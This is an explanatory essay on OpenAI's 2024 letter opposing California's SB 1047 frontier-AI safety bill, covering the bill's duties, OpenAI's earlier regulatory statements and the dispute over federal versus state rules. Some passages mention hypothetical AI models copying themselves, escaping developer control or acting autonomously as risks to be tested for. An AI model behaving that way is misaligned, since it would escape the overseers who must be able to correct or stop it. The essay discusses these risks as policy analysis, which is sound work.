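# OpenAI's August 2024 letter against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

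## What SB 1047 required when OpenAI wrote

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent Wiener a letter opposing it. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), especially for national security reasons, and that a state law would drive talent and companies out of California. Wiener replied the same day. A day later two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the company was opposing the kind of regulation it had asked for. The legislature passed the bill at the end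 of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Whether OpenAI's objections were fair depends partly on what the bill contained when Kwon wrote, and it had changed considerably by then. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a legislative tracker's version list, shows nine amended texts between the bill's introduction on 7 February and the letter, the last dated 19 August. A tenth followed on 22 August, and the legislature passed that version as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in a Californian news organisation's bill database, show that the final amendment changed only the membership of an oversight board. The bill Kwon opposed was otherwise the same as the one that later reached the governor.

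### From February to August

Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a response to federal inaction. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office described Congress as "paralyzed" and said that any model above the bill's threshold would be substantially more powerful than the systems then in existence.

Under the first version of the bill, a developer could avoid many of the duties by determining, before training, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of the model having a hazardous capability. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 with a form of that exemption still in it, and an Assembly committee then removed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of 18 June, responded to the complaint that the bill was too burdensome by saying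 that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The analysis defended a bill that the committee was about to amend and send on, but the staff wrote it before Wiener made further concessions.

Wiener announced that round of amendments on 15 August, after criticism from open-source developers and industry, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The amended text came out on 19 August, two days before the letter.

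### Which models, and which harms

A model counted as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated this cost itself, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. From 2027 a state body could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. If computing became cheaper, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could fall outside the bill because its training cost less than $100 million.

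The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less had no developer's duties. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the $10 million floor was meant to protect the open-source ecosystem, where people routinely adapt models that others have released. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

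The original developer's duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of the model and copies combined with other software. The definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended bill, treats any modified version as a derivative, which is probably what the drafters meant.

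The duties all turned on the risk of "critical harm". The bill recognised four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or for which it gives precise instructions;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
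- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", and the fourth kind of harm was open-ended. The bill excluded a harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, if other software did the damage without a material contribution from the model, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled it. Calvin said that, despite the first exclusion, a model that synthesised obscure virology papers into a route to a bioweapon would still fall under the bill, because only a specialist could have done that unaided.

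### A developer's duties

Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity good enough to prevent theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and every derivative under the developer's control. A developer that had published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies, because it did not control them. Before using the shutdown, a developer had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

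The third duty before training was to write a safety and security protocol, and most of the bill depended on it. The developer drew up its own protocol, which had to set out protections that would meet its duty of care if they worked, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a shutdown. The testing had to allow for the possibility that someone would modify the model after training to make it more dangerous. The bill prescribed no particular test or safeguard, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish it, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General. The developer could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential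 information, but the Attorney General could demand the full text.

A second group of duties applied before the developer released the model or put it to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that ran a new model inside its own business without selling it would therefore have come under them too. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
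- record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate them;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it.

"Reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court applying it under SB 1047 would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with comparably powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with rivals strengthened the duty to publish protocols,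 since a company with a thin protocol would have had to defend it in comparison with theirs.

Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit report, again with redactions. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first auditors might have had only their profession's general best practice to follow. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that.

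The developer also had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on the model, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

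The bill's whistleblower protections applied more broadly than its other provisions. A developer could not prevent employees, by contract or otherwise, from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protections also covered contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers. They applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and the employer had broken no law. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

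The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records on them, and be able to shut down their runs.

### Penalties, the Attorney General and the Board

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could bring a civil action. The only private claim the bill itself created was an employee's right to ask a court for an injunction under its whistleblower rules.

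The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later violation. Salaries and data costs did not count. If the computing power cost $100 million, about the minimum for a newly trained covered model, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

These penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onward that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that failed to publish its protocol but caused no such harm or threat would have faced a request for a court order instead. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them. A developer whose model had helped cause a $500 million disaster would have risked losing more in damages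 than in penalties.

The bill gave rule-making to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the agency had to update the computing thresholds, issue the rules for auditors and publish safety guidance. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve all of this before it could take effect. The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two each.

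The 19 August text, which was current when Kwon wrote, did not bar the Board's industry member from holding shares in a company the Board would regulate. The version the legislature passed included a 22 August amendment that barred members from having a financial interest in any such company and reserved the Speaker's two seats for academics with expertise in AI.

### What the August amendments removed

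Until mid-August, the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications, charge them fees and advise the Attorney General on violations. Wiener dropped the division and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. He also removed the requirement that executives certify compliance under penalty of perjury, replacing the certificate with the signed statement. According to Calvin, this left the bill with no new criminal liability.

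A subtler change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the older wording, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined this as less than full or practical certainty, but the standard still concerned outcomes. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so a company that took sensible steps to test and guard its model could meet the standard even if something went wrong. A smaller edit also narrowed the ban on release, which had applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm and now applied to an unreasonable risk that it "will".

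Wiener also dropped a requirement of uniform public pricing and deleted the passage that listed shutting down or deleting a model among the orders a court could make. Other changes were stricter on developers, bringing the yearly audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and adding a duty to publish protocols and audit reports. Still, the bill that OpenAI opposed on 21 August was milder overall than the version in print a week earlier.

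### Preemption, and who stood where

Kwon's case for federal rules touches on preemption, the U.S. constitutional doctrine that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. As of August 2024, Congress had passed no law preempting state rules on frontier AI, and SB 1047 would have given way to such a law.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California and the youth organisation Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, had backed it from the start, and Hinton told Wiener's office that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". By the time OpenAI wrote, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress already opposed the bill. So did several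 prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A group of California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had also come out against it.

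## What OpenAI had said about regulation before August 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke often about regulation between May 2023 and July 2024, and critics also judged him by a line from a private 2015 email. He or the company called for binding law in some of these statements and made voluntary promises in others. The statements also differ on who should be in charge: a new federal agency, an international authority, or the companies themselves.

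### The 2015 email

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, reproduces the email in full. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He imagined a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers as a start-up would if the project succeeded. He added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

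Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* identifies the email as a document from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman. When Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted the line in their August 2024 *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they replaced "we'd" with "[OpenAI would]". The substitution has some basis, since the idea grew into OpenAI, which Altman and Musk founded with others later in 2015. But the line was a single sentence at the end of a pitch for a project Altman hoped to start, and it named no regulator or rule. It is weak evidence of what the company thought about any particular law nine years later.

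### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Altman made his best-known statements on regulation on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called regulation of AI "essential". He wanted companies working on the most powerful models to meet safety requirements, including testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider" licensing or registration for both developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also proposed that a wide range of experts write and update the standards, and that governments look for ways to apply licensing globally.

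He was more definite in person. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, gives Altman's three:

- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, enforce safety standards, and take the licence away if necessary;
- a set of standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control, which a model would have to pass before release;
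- audits by independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, of whether the model met those standards.

These rules would have been binding, and a company that broke them could have lost its licence. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the whole hearing, contains the fuller exchanges. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence for tools like OpenAI's, Altman replied that OpenAI had "been calling for this". He also agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence. Senator Peter Welch compared an AI licence to the one a company needs before it builds a nuclear reactor, and Altman called this "a great analogy". Altman was asking for more regulation than IBM would accept. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses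 of AI instead.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that a licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. He did not know how long that would take. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to draw the line, Altman said the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to draw the line by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the line.

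Welch also asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman worried first that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also worried about a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm could not. He rejected the six-month pause in training that many researchers had called for that spring, and said what mattered was safety standards that a model had to meet before training.

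Altman was much vaguer about liability. When Senator Josh Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, Altman said he thought people could already sue, but that clearer laws would "definitely" be a good thing.

Nobody at the hearing asked Altman about state AI laws. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, came closest to raising the subject when he warned that companies might have to train a separate model for every country, and perhaps for Missouri and California too if their rules differed. Altman said he wanted to "echo support" for this, but then talked only about international standards. His remark is hard to read as a position for or against state laws.

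After the hearing the senators sent written questions, which Altman answered on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (2023). He wrote that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, without the "should consider" he had used in his testimony. Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. He did not specify how to define the models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

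The same answers show that the standards were far from ready, and that an agency of the kind Altman proposed would have had to write much of its rulebook from scratch. Kennedy had asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, and Altman did not give one. He described a process that OpenAI was "constantly refining", in which a safety board reviewed the most novel models. The company set numerical targets for some risks, such as the share of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and relied on judgment for others, including whether its understanding of the risks had settled.

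He also returned to liability, and thought a new framework should divide responsibility between AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to what each controlled. One factor would be whether the developer had "developed reasonable safeguards". He wrote that overly strict rules would lead companies to restrict useful features, while overly lax rules would let them profit at society's expense.

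### An international authority and a European law

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a more ambitious proposal. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and wrote that because existential risk was possible, governments could not simply react to events.

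They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, for AI. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing would come under this international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed its model. Tracking computing and energy use would help the authority find such projects. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then put it into law. They also suggested an agreement among leading developers to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier.

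They also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They did not specify the threshold, so the post does not directly establish whether a model trained with, say, 10^26 operations would have needed a licence.

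In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to soften the draft EU AI Act, citing documents the European Commission had released under freedom-of-information rules. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some lawmakers wanted to include general-purpose models among them. In a paper for officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed a proposal to treat a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, noting that another part of the draft already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI.

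The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's arguments contributed. OpenAI told *Time* that it had commented at the request of policymakers. In May 2023 Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, but he soon took this back. In 2022 OpenAI had objected to strict rules for models of GPT-3's generation, and Altman's licensing proposal in Washington would not have covered those models either.

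### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) set out in detail what a licensing regime might involve. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, four of its 24 authors, listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Leung and O'Keefe were among the main contributors. A fifth author, Yonadav Shavit, had worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Others came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer, or the author's agreement with every claim, so it shows what OpenAI's policy staff were working on but does not commit the company.

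The group argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release. It said industry self-regulation would be a useful start but probably not enough, and that government would need ways to set safety standards, see what developers were doing, and make them comply.

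To give regulators visibility, the group suggested mandatory disclosures, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Developers might also have to report accidents above a certain severity. To enforce compliance, a regulator could name offenders publicly, fine them or, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. The strictest option was to require a government licence for wide deployment, and possibly for development too, because someone could steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. The group thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that imposing them on the models of 2023 could be excessive. Regardless of licensing, it said developers should assess risks thoroughly, bring in outside experts, let the results decide whether and how to release a model, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

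In an appendix, the paper suggested that one way to define the models covered by regulation was to include any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of computing, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (arithmetic operations). It also suggested exempting all models below that threshold, so that small and academic developers would know the rules didn't apply to them. A footnote estimated the cost of that much computing at nearly $100 million or more. SB 1047 later used almost exactly these numbers, although by then President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also adopted 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the federal government. The paper suggested lowering the threshold over time, because better algorithms would make models below it more dangerous. SB 1047's cost condition would have tended to raise the threshold, since a model would need more computing to meet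 it as prices fell.

Anderljung and colleagues did not say which agency should be in charge. They wrote mainly with the United States in mind, and named national governments, such as those of the US and UK, as natural leaders. They worried that strict rules might drive companies to jurisdictions with looser ones. They thought one promising answer was to regulate the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based, because companies would still want to serve those customers. They cited the "California Effect", in which companies follow Californian rules even outside the state.

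### The White House and Seoul commitments

Altman had written in June 2023 that companies could make voluntary commitments while new laws were on their way. A month later, on 21 July, OpenAI and six other companies did so at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. They promised to:

- test their models before release, using their own staff and outside experts, for dangers that included help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication;
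- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft, including by insiders;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to show that audio and images came from AI;
- publish reports on the capabilities, limits and risks of significant new models;
- carry out research on AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

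The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. They set no passing score for the tests and did not require a company to withhold a model that did poorly on them. They came with no regulator or penalties, though American consumer-protection law can treat a broken public promise as deception. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

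OpenAI went further on release on 21 May 2024, when it and fifteen other companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each would also define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to be open about how they were implementing the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. OpenAI already had such a framework,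 the Preparedness Framework of December 2023.

These promises had no legal force either. Each company set its own thresholds, perhaps after consulting governments, and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The overlap between these promises and SB 1047's safety and security protocol became one of the main points in the former employees' letter.

### Summer 2024

On 22 July 2024, after press reports of safety and secrecy problems at OpenAI, five senators wrote to the company (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They asked for documentation of how it planned to meet its White House commitments, and asked whether it would let federal agencies test its next foundation model before release.

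Kwon, who would sign the SB 1047 letter three weeks later, replied on 31 July. According to a further letter from Senator Warren's office, dated 8 August (2024), he wrote that OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline for staff in March and had cancelled the clauses that stopped former employees from criticising it. He added that its handbook allowed staff to report concerns to any national, federal, state or local government agency. OpenAI had also said it was close to an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing advanced AI, early access to its next model. Warren's office asked in its August letter whether the institute could delay or stop a release. In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency with that sort of power, but the company was now describing a voluntary arrangement.

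Altman's emphasis had also shifted. His *Washington Post* article of 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", described a contest between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He called for stronger security against theft of models and data, large investment in data centres and power, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms for developing and deploying AI. He mentioned his earlier idea of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency as only one possible model, alongside a network of national AI safety institutes. The article did not repeat his call for a federal licensing agency or discuss SB 1047 or state law. OpenAI also endorsed several federal bills that summer.

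### How these requests compare with SB 1047

Much of what Altman requested in 2023 was similar to provisions in the bill. He wanted tests for dangerous capabilities before release, independent audits, published results, and a threshold that would exempt small developers. The largest difference was that under his plan an agency would decide which tests a model had to pass, whereas SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol and defend it later if the Attorney General sued.

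The licensing proposal went well beyond SB 1047, which never required developers to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. The August amendments had also removed the bill's planned regulator. The bill contained nothing like an international authority with power to restrict deployment, or a cap on the yearly growth of AI capability.

In other respects the bill went further than OpenAI's proposals. None of the company's statements included a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, or a right for a public official to seek uncapped damages after a disaster. Altman accepted that the law should give companies reason to prevent harm, and the "reasonable safeguards" in his written answers are similar to the bill's "reasonable care", but he proposed no liability rule. The paper that OpenAI staff had helped to write included legal protection for whistleblowers,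 while the company itself had described only internal policies.

Timing is harder to compare. Altman wanted licences for future models, not those of 2023, and Wiener likewise presented SB 1047 as a law for models beyond those that existed at the time. Altman told Ossoff that capabilities such as manipulation and help with novel biological agents would justify licensing, but he gave no way to measure them, so it is unclear from his statements whether the bill came too early.

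In these statements, OpenAI had not asked for a state law on frontier models or said it would accept one, nor had it publicly argued that states should stay out. Altman addressed his requests to Congress and foreign governments, and the superintelligence post envisaged action by companies, then countries, then an international body. The only phrase broad enough to cover a California statute was "all regulation", from the 2015 email.

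## The letter's case for federal rules, and Senator Wiener's answer

OpenAI's earlier statements had left open whether states should regulate frontier models. In his letter of 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon wrote that states should leave the subject to the federal government (OpenAI, 2024). Nearly all of the four-page letter concerns which level of government should make the rules, and Kwon wrote almost nothing about what a federal rule should require of companies like OpenAI.

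### Timing, recipients and concessions

The bill was near its final votes. BillSponsor's tracker page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, shows that the Assembly's appropriations committee approved it by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August. On 20 August it moved to third reading, the last stage before a vote of the whole Assembly. Kwon wrote to Wiener the next day and sent copies to Governor Newsom, who could veto the bill, to the Senate's leader, Mike McGuire, and to the members of the Assembly, who voted on it a week later.

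OpenAI also wanted the public to see the letter, and it emailed a copy to the news site PYMNTS, which published *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Bloomberg obtained the letter too, and Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) shortly after noon California time. Wiener's office published his answer, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), the same day.

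Kwon's letter has a short introduction and four headed sections, on national security, the technological lead of the United States and California, existing federal efforts, and the future role of the states. His warning that talent would leave California appears in the section on the technological lead. He argues for federal rules throughout the letter.

Before objecting to the bill, Kwon thanked Wiener for his leadership and for his staff's engagement with OpenAI over several months. He wrote that the company supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and other opponents had argued that the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. Kwon cited Lofgren on the risk to California's economy but did not repeat that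 argument.

Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill more harshly. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of a coalition of business groups, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said amendments could not fix it. The Chamber also wanted a national approach, and pointed to the voluntary commitments that many of its members had made at the White House. Kwon accepted the bill's aim, while the Chamber did not think the bill could achieve it, but neither offered Wiener a change that would have won their support.

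### National security and federal expertise

Kwon's main example was the danger from CBRN weapons. He objected that the bill relied on state bodies, such as the Attorney General's office and the planned Board of Frontier Models, to enforce protections against it. He argued that CBRN risks have "national security implications best managed by the federal government".

He then listed the federal bodies he had in mind:

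- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- the Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute;
- the National Security Council;
- the defence and intelligence agencies.

These bodies, he wrote, had the resources and knowledge to manage crises related to AI and to handle the international consequences.

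Kwon supported this step only with the list. He cited no federal official who thought the bill would get in the way, and described no case in which a state lawsuit or rule would interfere with federal work. His premise is still easy to accept, because intelligence about foreign weapons programmes is a federal matter, and so is the classified information that someone might need to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons were dangerous.

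It is harder to turn that premise into an objection to SB 1047. The bill would not have put any state official in charge of managing a weapons crisis, and the federal agencies on Kwon's list would have kept all their existing powers. Much of what the bill covered had little to do with foreign policy. For instance, it defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have on security, the economy, health or safety "in the state". California would have to deal with the consequences of an attack on its power or water supply regardless of who regulated the model.

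Kwon did not raise one of the more specific national security objections to the bill. Developers would have had to report incidents to California's Attorney General, but not to any federal agency. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model, the bill would have guaranteed a warning to the state but not to the federal government. Supporters could have fixed this by adding a federal agency to the reporting clause.

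Wiener answered the security argument by writing that requiring companies to test their models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm "can only strengthen our national security". This is partly right, because a company that tests before release whether its model can help make biological weapons learns something useful to federal agencies, whichever government required the test. But "can only" is too strong. Published safety documents might have helped an attacker, which is why the bill let developers redact passages to protect public safety. A rule that slowed American companies without slowing Chinese ones would also have had a security drawback. Wiener did not discuss the size of that drawback, and Kwon did not estimate it.

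Wiener also named two supporters with defence backgrounds. John "Jack" Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He called the bill a "balanced legislative proposal" that continued where the White House executive order on AI had left off, and said it addressed the most dangerous near-term risks at the state level. Andrew Weber had been Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, a job that covered most of the category of risk on which Kwon had based his argument.

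The two endorsers had long experience of the federal role in this field and saw no reason for a state to stay out of it. They were former officials speaking for themselves, not for the Defense Department, and their support does not settle whether California had the expertise to enforce its law well. But Kwon cited no comparable figure to support his security argument. The members of Congress he cited had warned mainly about innovation and the economy in the passages he used.

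### Competition for scarce experts

Kwon also argued that if states competed with the federal government for "scarce talent and resources", the limited expertise would be spread more thinly across agencies, and policy against security risks would become weaker and more fragmented. He gave no figures for how many experts the federal agencies employed or needed, or how many California would have hired.

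The argument has some force in principle. Few people in 2024 could both evaluate a frontier model and judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen, and the companies paid far more than any government. If several states had each built a technical agency, those agencies would have competed for the same people.

The bill's August amendments, however, had removed much of the reason to worry that California would draw experts away from federal agencies. Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed its own technical staff, leaving an existing state agency and the Board. Kwon did not mention the division, so he seems to have been writing about the amended bill. As Calvin explained in his overview of the amendments, they also enlarged the Board from five members to nine and added expertise on CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Only one of the nine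 seats was for a CBRN specialist. Even if California had needed a few more as advisers or court witnesses, it would probably have taken few experts from the federal agencies.

The bill's audits might have strained the supply of experts more than its state bodies would have, because auditors would have needed people who understood both the models and the dangers. But a federal audit rule would have created the same demand, and Altman had asked Congress for independent audits in 2023. The shortage is more a reason to phase in auditing, whether state or federal, than a reason to prefer one government over the other.

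### The patchwork

In the letter's introduction, Kwon contrasted a federally driven set of policies with "a patchwork of state laws" and wrote that the federal approach would foster innovation and let the United States lead in setting global standards. He later added that federal policies could offer "clarity and certainty" to AI companies. He did not name another state's law that conflicted with SB 1047, or a requirement that would keep a company from complying with two states' laws at once.

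In August 2024 it would have been difficult to name a state AI law that conflicted with SB 1047. States had begun to pass AI laws, but on other subjects. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited Utah, which required generative AI systems to tell consumers that they were synthetic, and Colorado, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The paper distinguished SB 1047 from these efforts to limit harmful or misleading outputs. A company could label its chatbot in Utah, check its hiring software for bias in Colorado and test its largest models under a Californian law without the three requirements conflicting.

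Kwon's complaint therefore concerned what might happen if other states followed California, which was a reasonable worry. Developers offer the same frontier model everywhere, and training a separate version for each state, a danger Gary Marcus had raised at the 2023 Senate hearing, would be absurd. States could also set different deadlines for reporting incidents, different definitions of a dangerous model, or different audits of the same safety plan. Complying with each difference would take money and staff time even if no two laws conflicted. By 2026 the worry was less hypothetical. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office, referred to state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

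The burden of a patchwork depends on what the state laws require. SB 1047 let developers design their own safety protocols, so a company could probably have used one good protocol to comply with several laws of this type. This would have been much harder with laws that prescribed particular tests or safeguards. Kwon did not make this distinction, which would have favoured Wiener's bill.

Companies might instead have followed California's rules everywhere, which is known as the California Effect. There would then have been no patchwork, but one state's legislators would have set policy for people in the other 49, who had no vote for them. This is a more serious objection to state regulation than the burden of complying with several laws, because it would remain even if every company found compliance easy. Kwon came close to it when he wrote that the "broad and significant implications of AI"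 for competitiveness and national security required federal rules, but he did not develop the thought.

Wiener replied that there was no federal law to prefer over SB 1047. He did not address the letter's arguments about a patchwork of state laws or scarce experts.

### Whether to wait for Congress

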